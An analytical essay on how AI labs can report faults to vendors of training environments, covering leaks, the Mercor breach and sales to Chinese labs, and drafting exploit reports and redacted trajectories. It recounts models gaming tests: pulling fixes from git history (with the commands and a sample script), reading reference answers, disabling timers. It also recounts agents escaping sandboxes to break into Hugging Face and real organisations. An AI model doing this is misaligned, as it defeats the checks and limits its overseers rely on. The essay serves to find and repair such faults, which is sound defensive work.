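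Feedback creates a security risk when it helps someone attack or misuse something. A log might contain a working password or an internal address, and a set of exploit descriptions might show what the lab's monitoring misses. In cybersecurity or biology environments, an account of how a model solved a task could also teach a dangerous skill. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, raised the possibility of such dual use when it investigated vendors' sales to Chinese labs, though EconoTimes notes that the investigation did not establish that any sales covered those fields.

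Sending feedback to a vendor can expose a lab to legal risk. If an environment holds real emails or licensed code, the lab may have no right to share trajectories that contain them. If a lab writes to a vendor that its model deleted files or entered a website without permission, that letter could turn up in a lawsuit.

Much of the remaining feedback would only embarrass the lab. Admitting that a model cheated on 60 of 500 tasks is unflattering, but competitors have the same problem, and labs have published much worse about themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

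Employees may be more cautious than their company, since they can lose their jobs over what they tell outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan quotes the company as saying that they had violated policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three accuse OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator (not a vendor) that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Their letter says that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

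### Other customers, former staff and new owners

The most ordinary way for a lab's information to spread from a vendor is through the vendor's other customers. Mercor's customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Competitors can benefit even if nobody at the vendor breaks a confidence. If one lab reports that a grader accepts hardcoded answers, the vendor fixes the grader, and every customer whose tasks use the same code gets the fix. This would improve models in general, but one lab would have paid to find the fault and its competitors would get the fix for free.

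Labs evidently pay a great deal to keep a training advantage to themselves. Dagher reports that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. But exclusivity over an environment can hardly cover everything the vendor's engineers learned from repairing it. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that vendors develop their methods for writing grading rules on custom projects for labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, then use the same methods to make standard datasets for several buyers. It calls these datasets the vendors' best-margin product, without giving figures. If that is right, vendors get their best margins by reusing what they learned from one customer to make products for others.

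Employees who move between vendors also take knowledge about labs with them. According to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026), Mercor was trying to recruit employees of micro1, a competing vendor, in February 2026, and one message promised an "extremely aggressive offer". An engineer who has spent a year repairing environments for one lab knows what that lab's models get wrong. If the engineer then joins a vendor that works for another lab, a confidentiality agreement may stop them from describing what went wrong at the first lab, but they will still know where to look for problems.

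A change in a vendor's ownership can suddenly alter the risk. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, then one of the largest data vendors, for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive. OpenAI and other labs then stopped buying from Scale, and OpenAI cited a conflict of interest, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025). Reuters reported that Google also planned to leave, and Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* links this to competitors' fears that strategy and technology would leak.

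There is no public evidence that Scale passed any lab's secrets to Meta. The labs left because it could, but leaving protected only the information they had not yet sent, since Scale still had their earlier orders and comments. Before writing a frank report to a small vendor, a lab has to consider who might own that vendor in two years.

Environment vendors sometimes change hands. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs environments and in which Mercor's founder, Brendan Foody, had already invested (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). Anything a lab had confided to Deeptune would now be in the hands of a company that supplies most of that lab's competitors. Foreign investment raises the same concern for governments. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, warns that such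 investment in US data vendors could give competitors access to valuable data and intellectual property.

### The Mercor breach

The best-documented loss of data from a vendor is the breach at Mercor. According to The Next Web, a group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy, a security scanner, and through it obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. With the maintainer's credentials, it released two poisoned copies of the library on 27 March 2026. These stayed online for about 40 minutes and stole passwords, keys and cloud logins from every machine that installed them. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected, and found that the breach had exposed about four terabytes of its data.

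Wired then reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated, and a spokesperson said the breach had not affected OpenAI's user data, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. Anthropic made no public comment at first, though GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* describes it as reviewing what it might have lost. A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed the attack and began to auction the data, but GRC Report considers TeamPCP the more likely attacker. On 1 April a plaintiff filed a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people whose personal data was at risk.

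It is much less clear what the attackers learned about the labs. The Next Web says the breach may have exposed how Mercor's customers select data, label it and plan their training. But the same article, citing court filings and the hackers' own claims, lists the stolen data as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These total slightly more than the four terabytes, and none of them is a lab's training data. That is only mildly reassuring, because a lab's instructions for grading legal work would fit in a few megabytes and could be in a code repository without being listed separately.

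Mercor recovered quickly. Lazarus writes that by July it reported $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, Dina (2026) writes that it was also in talks by then that would double its valuation to $20 billion, and describes the breach as having cost it Meta. Losing Meta must have hurt, but a vendor that keeps growing this fast after a breach costs it such a customer has less reason to fear the next breach than labs might want.

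### Sales to Chinese labs

US labs and many politicians worry most about vendors selling to customers in China. In August 2026 Forbes reported an estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. The estimate is third-hand. According to Roko's Basilisk, it came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who based it on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes points out that it covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for environments.

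The sales reported for individual vendors account for only a small part of the $500 million. Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and that about 2% of its second-quarter revenue was Chinese. If half of the $614 million came in the second quarter, Chinese labs paid Mercor about $6 million that quarter, a rate of about $25 million a year. AfterQuery, another vendor, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. The two add up to about $75 million a year, so most of the $500 million would go to vendors whose sales nobody has reported.

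In a November investigation, ChinaTalk named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese labs, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing. It also reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied between companies and doesn't show that all nine sold environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these did much to improve two of the labs' models. Scale AI, by contrast, walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds.

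These sales are legal, and Dagher, writing in Lawfare, wants the US government to stop them. An existing Justice Department programme bars or restricts sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China, but it excludes data that doesn't relate to individuals, so it misses most training data. Dagher proposes extending it to made-to-order training services, including environments. Vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers, and would have to check who owned every other customer and what the data would be used to train. Environments open to the public would be exempt. Dagher argues that good training data is scarce because it takes expertise and computing power to make, and that China would have to use its own to replace any data it couldn't buy. Dagher also expects enforcement to be manageable, because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers.

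The idea has support in Congress. In a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), two House committees found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Representative Michael McCaul has warned vendors to give up their Chinese customers if they want government contracts. The state-owned Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) treats that demand as a sign of American anxiety.

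A more substantial reply comes from Sean Cai, a data consultant, who told Forbes that restrictions would damage open-source work in the United States, because only the two or three labs rich enough to build their own networks of experts would survive them, as Roko's Basilisk reports. A ban might also fail to cut off Chinese labs, because Appen, one of the oldest data-labelling companies, is based in Australia and increasingly serves Chinese model builders, as Palazzolo notes, and because China has vendors of its own. Dagher quotes a researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry", but by September UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Dagher accepts that some data would get through anyway but argues that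 raising China's costs would still be an improvement.

In December 2026 the head of micro1 and a founder of Scale AI criticised Mercor for its Chinese sales. Foody replied that Chinese customers bring in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. That share is lower than the 2% reported for the spring, but it may rise. Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year to win customers, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

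None of this reporting describes a vendor passing one lab's feedback to another. Feedback is more likely to help a competitor by improving the vendor's product. If a US lab helps a vendor repair its grading code, the vendor's next Chinese customer may get better environments as a result. A lab that considers this unacceptable has a reason to stay silent even about faults that reveal nothing about its own models.

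### How much the secrecy protects

Some labs publish much of what others hide. Xiaomi has published how many tasks and rollouts went into each training step of MiMo-V2.6, and it has released training environments whose faults outsiders now document in public. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of those environments have leaks in their Git logs, which record changes to the code. *Avalon-M1* reports a much lower share, perhaps because it counted a different kind of leak or checked different tasks. Releasing the training figures and the environments doesn't seem to have done Xiaomi much harm. But a lab that is catching up gains more from openness than a leader does, so Anthropic or OpenAI could reasonably decline to do the same.

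Secrets about training also lose their value quickly. Once a lab releases a model, anyone can run it on the tasks and measure its pass rates, so the earlier figures stay secret for a few months at most. The path of improvement during training remains secret, but competitors soon have newer models to worry about. If Wu is right about how fast environments have to grow more complex, competitors can learn little from last year's order about what a lab needs now. A late report could still help the vendor, because faulty grading code is often reused in later batches.

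The Mercor breach should be the best test of how much harm a leak does, but so far there is no public evidence that any competitor built a better model with the stolen data. The attackers tried to sell it. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argued that the breach could shape technological competition, since specialised data is one of the few advantages that US labs still have. The lack of public evidence is less reassuring than it first appears, because a competitor that used stolen grading rules would be unlikely to announce it.

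Labs can reasonably reply that small disclosures add up. One vendor might learn the number of rollouts per task, another the date an exploit first appeared, and a third the pass rates for legal work. Each fact reveals little by itself, but someone who had all three could begin to reconstruct the training run. Outsiders already combine public information this way. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Ho (2026) infers Chinese labs' strategies from their job ads, each of which presumably seemed harmless to the recruiter who posted it.

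Leaks are also permanent, and they become more likely as more vendors receive the feedback. Suppose a lab sends detailed feedback to 12 vendors, each with a 3% chance per year of leaking it (an invented figure). The chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.97¹², or 31%, and within three years it is 67%. If the information is useful for only six months, the chance of a leak in that time is 17%. The calculation assumes that vendors leak independently, which the LiteLLM attack shows is too generous. A single poisoned library could expose several vendors on the same day and give one attacker all the fragments.

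This answer is strongest for numbers and reasoning text, which a competitor can collect and combine. It is much weaker for faults in the vendor's own code. If a lab reports that a certain test passes whenever the function returns a constant, the vendor learns about a test it wrote itself, and the report would be equally true whichever model had found the fault. A competitor who stole a hundred such reports would learn a lot about the vendor's tests but rather little about the lab, apart from which tasks the lab had bought and which faults it had noticed.

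## Exploit reports

An exploit report shows a vendor how to earn a high score on one of its tasks without solving the task. The lab writes the report from a trajectory and sends the vendor only the report. If the lab writes it well, an engineer at the vendor can reproduce the fault within minutes while learning almost nothing about the model that found it.

No lab appears to have published an exploit report that it sent to an environment vendor. But one fault is publicly documented in enough detail to show how a lab could write such a report.

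### The leak in SWE-bench Verified

The later fixes stayed in SWE-bench's containers because Git stores each change to the code as a commit, and restoring the files to an earlier state can leave later commits in the hidden `.git` folder. A model that runs `git log --all` gets a list of those commits, including the fix.

SWE-bench Verified had this leak despite careful review. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 tasks went into the benchmark in 2024. The reviewers could not have spotted the leak from the instructions and tests, and the maintainers believed their code for removing later history was sufficient. In 2025 researchers at Meta reported that agents were finding the fixes anyway. The leak had gone unnoticed partly because only recent models seemed to look in the later history.

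In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain published the commands that Composer 2.5, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor, used to take a fix from a repository's history. The model displayed the later commit with `git show 895abd8929`, then ran `git cherry-pick 895abd8929`, which copies a commit's changes into the current code. A vendor would need little more than those two lines to understand the fault.

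### What goes into a report

Suppose a vendor's task asks a model to make a Python date library accept years before 1970, and the task has the same leak.

| Part of the report | In this case |
|---|---|
| Task and version | `dates-118`, third delivery, with the container's digest (a fingerprint of its contents) |
| Starting state | A fresh container with no network access |
| Shortest sequence of actions | Find a later commit that mentions 1970, then apply it |
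| Score | 1.0 out of 1.0, where doing nothing scores 0 |
| Why this doesn't solve the task | The model copied the developers' fix from the repository |
| Script that reproduces it | Four lines, given below |
| Proposed test for the repair | The repository holds no commits from after the starting point |

The lab has to give the exact version because old copies stay in use. SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history from their containers and cleaned up further in early 2026. But Jain explains in a footnote that Cursor had copied its containers before the repair, so its models could still use the leak.

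The lab also has to explain why the result doesn't count as a solution, which is harder for a leak than for a weak grader. If a model hardcodes the expected answers, anyone can try a new input and see that the bug is still there. In the date library, however, the bug is gone and every legitimate test passes, so a vendor who received only the finished code would conclude that the task had worked.

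### From a trajectory to a script

The lab's engineer first confirms that the exploit is real. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes flagging suspicious runs by looking for unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Both methods produced so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose runs for its staff to read. In one coding task, agents often tried to read answers that METR had never given them. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, which is reasonable in a study of models. But the task leaked no answers, so a vendor who received a report about it would have looked for a fault that didn't exist.

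Next, the engineer removes the model's reasoning and command outputs, and cuts the list of commands down to those needed to reproduce the undeserved score. The standard method for this is delta debugging. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) credits its minimising algorithm to Zeller and Hildebrandt, who described it in 2002 as a way to find the smallest input that still makes a program fail.

In the invented case, the trajectory has 38 commands. The model found the later commit with command 12 and applied it with command 31. A program replays the first 19 commands in a fresh container and runs the grader, then does the same with the last 19. Neither half earns the score, so the program divides the list into quarters and tries leaving out one at a time. It can drop commands 1–9 and 20–28 without losing the score, which leaves 20 commands. The program repeats this with smaller pieces until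 every remaining command is necessary. *SkillReducer* (2026) gives this stopping point in its definition of the method.

| Stage (illustrative) | What is left |
|---|---|
| Trajectory as recorded | 38 commands, their outputs and 11,000 words of reasoning |
| Reasoning and outputs removed | 38 commands |
| After delta debugging | 2 commands |
| After rewriting | A four-line script |

The engineer first has to edit command 31 so that it takes the commit's identifier from the output of command 12. The model typed the identifier out, so without the edit, command 31 would earn the score by itself. The program would then discard the search, and the vendor couldn't see how a model finds the commit.

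Delta debugging needs up to n² + 3n replays for n commands, or 1,558 for 38 commands, but it usually needs far fewer. Zeller and Hildebrandt used 139 automated tests to narrow the cause of a Mozilla browser crash from 95 user actions to three and from 896 lines of a web page to one. At a minute per replay, 139 tests would take a little over two hours of machine time.

A program that checks only the score can end up isolating a different fault, or none. *SEDCoT* (2026), which uses delta debugging to help models translate COBOL programs, gives the example of a crashing input that the method reduces to "ab" because "ab" also causes a crash, perhaps for another reason. In the date library, the model might have read the fix in the history and typed it into the file. The shortest sequence that earns the score would then be that one edit, which looks like an honest solution. The engineer therefore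 needs a second condition. For a leak, the script must contain no code from the fix. For a weak grader, the finished work must still fail a check that a correct solution passes.

Compiler developers already rely on this kind of reduction. *DDOR* (2026) mentions C-Reduce, a tool that shrinks a program to a small, reproducible test case for a compiler bug. A company whose confidential program crashes a compiler can send the developers only a few lines that still crash it.

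Labs could automate much of this work. *TRIM* (2026) removes unnecessary code from coding agents' edits and checks the result with each task's own tests. The researchers also gave agents the same job without a special algorithm, with a budget of six hours and $5.60 per attempt. Isolating an exploit would require different success conditions, but the computing cost should be similar.

The engineer then replays the short sequence, without the model, in a clean copy of the container as the vendor delivered it. If the replay fails, the exploit may have depended on files left over from an earlier rollout or on something the lab added, such as a tool with internet access. The vendor can't fix a fault that exists only in the lab's setup.

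After that, the engineer takes out whatever is peculiar to the lab, including internal paths, tool names, run numbers and the model's comments. Comments can reveal a surprising amount. In one exploit that METR published, OpenAI's o3 wrote a note inside the code explaining that it would return the reference answer if it could see it. Rewriting the exploit from scratch is safer than deleting words from the model's version. The script for the date library might read:

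```
cd /task/repo
fix=$(git log --all --not HEAD --format=%H --grep='1970' | tail -1)
git cherry-pick --no-commit "$fix"
/task/grade
```

The second line finds the oldest later commit whose message mentions 1970, the third applies it, and the fourth runs the grader.

Finally, a colleague who hasn't seen the trajectory gets the report and the vendor's container. The colleague runs the script, checks the score and describes what the vendor should repair. If the colleague has to ask the engineer a question, the vendor would have had to ask it too. The colleague can also list everything a reader could infer about the lab's model from the report, and object if the engineer has removed too much. Anthropic does something similar with its risk reports, asking the reviewers who see the full text whether the redactions are appropriate.

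The proposed test for the repair should rerun the script and also check for the underlying fault. A vendor could make the script fail by disabling `git cherry-pick` or rewording one commit message, while leaving the fix in the repository. A better test counts the later commits with `git rev-list --count --all --not HEAD`, which should return zero, and runs `git fsck --unreachable --no-reflogs`, which should list no leftover objects. The vendor can run both commands on every coding task it has built, including those the lab never bought.

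### What the report still reveals

Even a careful report reveals that the lab uses this task and that its model had found the flaw by a certain date. This usually discloses little when the leak is as well known as this one, but it discloses more if the behaviour is new for that lab's models. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Shi reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes from Git history in 25% of examined trials and Opus 4.7 in 18%. Gemini models did so in about 1% on average, and Shi saw no attempts by GPT models. If OpenAI reported this exploit, the vendor might infer that an unreleased model searches Git history for fixes when earlier GPT models did not.

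If the lab reproduces the exploit with a public model and names that model in the report, the vendor has less reason to assume that the lab's next model found the exploit. The vendor also learns that the fault matters for public models. The lab can't do this for exploits that only its newest model can find, which are also the ones the vendor is least likely to discover without help.

### What it costs and what it leaves out

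No lab has published how long an exploit report takes to write. If each one takes an engineer three hours, mostly to confirm the exploit and rewrite the script, then reporting 60 tasks that a model cheated on in 60 different ways would take 180 hours. A busy team would probably write only a few of those reports. If all 60 tasks share one fault, the lab needs only one report and a list of task names. Sorting suspicious runs by cause before writing anything can therefore save time, but it takes skill. METR found that some hacks are recognisable only to someone who knows the task and reads the code closely.

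A script that reproduces an exploit doesn't show the vendor how often models use it. In METR's tests, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one research task. A vendor with a long list of repairs would want to fix a task like that one first.

Exploit rates would help vendors only if the lab said what it was counting. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that Datacurve's study of SWE-Bench Pro found Opus 4.6 and 4.7 taking solutions from the history in more than 12% of reviewed rollouts. Shi's figures are higher, but they count attempts, which may have failed, and lack exact denominators.

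The script also leaves out what led the model to cheat. In one task Jain describes, the agent was investigating an old bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The container included a copy of jq from after the fix, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. It concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. A vendor who received only the commands for finding the fix would close the leak but leave the wrong version of jq in place, which would still confuse an honest model. The lab could have explained the version problem in one sentence without quoting any of the model's reasoning.

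Some causes of cheating lie outside the vendor's product. Jain notes that the model tried to cheat more often when the instructions told it to work without stopping. A vendor can't change instructions that the lab adds during training, and it may not know about them. It can, however, hide a scoring function, and METR suspects that the model cheated more on one set of METR's tasks because it could see the whole function.

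Vendors may also repair only the instance they read about. For SWE-bench's history leak, thorough cleaning takes several steps. In *Preventing agent cheating*, Superconductor, a company that runs coding agents, describes how it keeps only the history that leads to the starting commit. It deletes remote links and other references, including Git's temporary pointers, clears the log of earlier positions, and removes any objects that nothing points to. A vendor that deleted only one branch would have completed just part of the first step.

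Even with a clean history, a model may still be able to reach the public web, as it could in OpenSWE. Jain reports that an automated auditor read 731 trajectories of Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and found that the model had taken the fix from the public web in 57% of them and from the repository's history in 9%. Cursor's stricter setup therefore replaces the history with a single commit and blocks network access except for downloading approved software packages. Under this setup, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar setup that removes all history after the date of the bug report and allows no network access. To prompt repairs like these, the lab would have to explain the general problem, that the model can obtain the original fix, and give the script as one example.

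Asking the model not to cheat made almost no difference when METR tried four such additions to the instructions for one task, with 20 runs each. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), which reproduces some of the results, reports that o3 cheated in 80% of runs (16 of 20) with the original instructions and in 95% (19 of 20) when asked to use only the methods the designer probably intended. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no evidence that asking helps.

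An exploit report also makes it particularly easy for the vendor to repair the environments of the lab's rivals, since the script and the test will run unchanged on other customers' tasks. For a fault like the history leak, the lab gives away little, because the repair is already public. A new exploit in a shared simulated office is a harder case, and the lab may prefer that the vendor fix the lab's copy first.

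### Exploits that labs and auditors have published

METR's 2025 account is close to what a builder needs. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to compute running totals on a graphics chip. The scorer had already computed the correct answer, and o3's code searched the functions that were running, found the answer and returned it. The code also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast. METR published part of the code and a link to the transcript. An engineer could use these to decide to keep the reference answer in a separate process and protect the timing functions. When developers detect a hack, METR advises them to patch the scoring function rather than punish the model, which may teach it to hide the next one.

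METR could be this open because the faults were in its own tasks and it had no training run to protect. Cursor trains models and had more to lose, but Jain still published commands that Cursor's own model had used and reported that Composer 2.5 had the study's largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro. Builders can copy Cursor's repair from the post, but they would need a list of affected tasks to know which old results to discard.

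Other benchmark audits vary in how much they help a builder fix problems. OpenAI's example of a test that requires a function name the task never mentions includes everything needed for a repair. A score gap alone is much less useful. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that the score of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, differs by 21.48 percentage points depending on whether the benchmark has protections against hacking. The builder learns from this that cheating is common, but has to look elsewhere in the post to find which exploits to block.

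Labs also discuss reward hacking in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes evaluations of reward hacking and other risks. These evaluations help customers and researchers judge how inclined a model is to cheat, but an environment builder would need to know which task let the model cheat and how.

OpenAI gave a more useful explanation in April 2026, when it described why several of its models kept mentioning goblins. According to MIRI, a reward model, which scores outputs during training, gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained later models on their outputs, which strengthened the habit. Anyone who uses a language model as a grader can test for a similar fault by adding an irrelevant detail to an answer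 and checking whether the score goes up. Others could learn from this fault in OpenAI's training without OpenAI having to publish a trajectory.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, gives much less detail. It describes four kinds of action: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic left out the names of most organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and shortened its descriptions for the same reason. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic also omitted the number of incidents, the number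 of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected.

A builder could still use the link-shortening case to test whether its own fetch tool opens a shortened link to a forbidden page. The description of the server case is too vague to suggest a similar test. But Anthropic was writing for the public about other people's websites, and may have given the affected organisations more detail in private. According to Rijo, it is also scanning the training environments in which Claude has internet access and plans to report new cases, so later reports may describe faults that an environment vendor could repair.

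The closest public case of a lab reporting a fault to an outside builder is in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, a company that builds security tests, had supplied environments in which Claude was supposed to break into fictional systems. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the environments were connected, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, found the incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. On 30 July it published an account that named Irregular and accepted part of the blame.

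Anthropic found the three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. A vendor running ten trial rollouts would almost certainly miss behaviour that rare. But anyone could easily have tested for the underlying fault before the first run by trying to open an outside web page from each machine. A one-line connection test would have provided enough information to fix the fault without revealing anything about Claude.

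Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed and which also occurred in an environment from the same partner. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments, and found no others as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run. The classifier protects against this whole class of behaviour inside Anthropic, but the vendor still needs to close the connection for its other customers.

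Harm to outsiders probably explains much of the speed and openness in July. Anthropic had to warn three organisations that its model had broken into their systems, and it could hardly do that without also telling Irregular. When a model copies a bug fix during training, the lab loses computing time but nobody outside is hurt, so the lab is under much less pressure to tell the vendor.

### Borrowing from software security

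Security researchers have long reported software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, normally allows 90 days. A widely used scale grades severity from 0 to 10 according to how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage it could do. When the maker releases the repair, it usually credits the finder by name.

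A lab could adopt the severity grade almost unchanged. Three levels would probably be enough: stop using the task, repair it before the next delivery, or repair it when convenient. The grade would also give the vendor some idea of how common an exploit is without the lab sharing a figure from the training run.

The 90-day deadline used in software security suits training environments less well. A lab may finish training on a task long before then, so the next delivery is a more natural deadline. In software security, the finder can also threaten to publish the flaw once the deadline passes. A lab would seldom want to reveal which tasks it had bought, so it would have to use payment or future orders as leverage instead. Publicly thanking a lab by name would also reveal that it was a customer, but the vendor could reward it privately, for example with a discount.

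Labs' exploit reports differ from security researchers' reports mainly in how freely the finder can explain how they discovered the flaw. Security researchers usually have no reason to keep this secret. They may have read the code or fed the program random inputs, and many gladly publish their methods because it helps their reputation. If the software's maker can't reproduce the flaw, they can answer questions until it can. A lab found its flaw by training an unreleased model, so it may have to refuse when the vendor asks how often the exploit appeared or what the model tried beforehand. Because the vendor may never get a fuller second report, having a colleague test the report before it is sent is more useful for a lab than for a security researcher.

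## Redacted trajectories

A lab can show a vendor how a model's attempt went wrong by sharing a redacted trajectory, a record of the attempt with the sensitive parts removed, summarised or rewritten. The vendor needs this when a grader penalises correct work, an instruction confuses the model, or the environment changes during a long run. An exploit report doesn't suit these faults because it relies on a short script that reproduces an undeserved score, and in these cases the model does badly.

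METR found such faults in its own tasks in November 2025, while evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its staff read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven problematic tasks that had previously just seemed hard. Some were ambiguously worded, and others assumed abilities that METR's agent didn't have. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a human. Leaving out the seven tasks raised that figure from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

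Trajectories can also show that a model started cheating because its task was broken. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. An exploit report would have described how the agents cheated, but their reasoning also revealed the impossible tasks and the mistaken belief, both of which a builder could fix.

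### What each field reveals

No lab has published rules for redacting the trajectories it sends to vendors, so this table bases its treatment of each field on what that field would reveal.

| Field | What it tells the vendor | What it tells a competitor | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the lab's standing instructions) | Whether the lab's own instructions caused the failure | Internal tools, rules and working methods | Remove, but summarise any line that affected the failure |
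| Task prompt | Which version the model received | That the lab uses this task | Keep, and point out any changes the lab made |
| Reasoning text | What the model misunderstood | How the model solves problems, and text to train on | Remove, or rewrite in a sentence or two |
| Actions | Where the run went wrong | The model's skills and habits | Keep those near the failure, and rename the lab's tools |
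| Tool outputs | What the environment returned | Little, if they come from the vendor's software | Keep, after checking for passwords and personal data |
| Timing | Timeouts, stale data, clock faults | The model's speed and the date of the run | Keep minutes since the start, and remove dates |
| Sampling settings (such as how random the output is) | Whether a length limit cut the run short | Details of the training method | Remove, but mention a limit if the run hit it |
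| Score | Which check failed | Little from a single run | Keep the result of each check, and remove averages |

Tool outputs are often the most useful field for the vendor and the least sensitive for the lab, because the vendor's own software produced them. If a simulated database returned an old record, the vendor can start looking for the fault with only that output.

Small details in a trajectory can reveal information that a lab wants to keep secret. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI replaced agents' remaining budgets with phrases such as "large budget" and withheld some figures about the transcripts. It also substituted "big" for part of the name that one agent had given itself, which suggests that the name contained a number. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) estimated the length of GPT-5.4 mini's hidden reasoning from the token counts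 that OpenAI reports for billing. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that logs with no visible reasoning can still contain it in encrypted form, sometimes with passwords. A lab that deletes the reasoning should therefore also delete the token counts and any encrypted fields.

### A trajectory before and after redaction

In this invented case, a vendor has built a simulated accounting program whose clock starts at 23:30 on 31 March and keeps running. The vendor's engineers finished the task in ten minutes, so they never saw the clock pass midnight. The lab's model works more slowly.

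| Part of the trajectory | As recorded | As sent to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Run `ledger-c/4471`. Use `fastsh` for all commands. Stop at 400,000 tokens. | Removed, with a note: "Our instructions didn't mention dates." |
| Task prompt | Pay every supplier invoice that is due this month. | Unchanged |
| Actions, 14:02–14:09 | Lists the invoices due in March and pays all 14 | Minutes 0–7: the same actions, with `fastsh` renamed `shell` |
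| Actions, 14:09–14:36 | Checks each payment against the supplier's bank details | Minutes 7–34: "The model checked its payments (41 steps left out)." |
| Tool output | `2026-04-01 00:04` | Unchanged |
| Reasoning text | "It's April, so I paid the wrong month. Earlier ledger tasks compared closing balances, so reverse everything first." | "The model took 'this month' to mean April." |
| Last actions | Reverses the 14 payments and pays 9 invoices due in April | Unchanged |
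| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, 64 rollouts | Removed |
| Score | 0 (average for this task: 0.31) | 0: "14 March invoices unpaid" |

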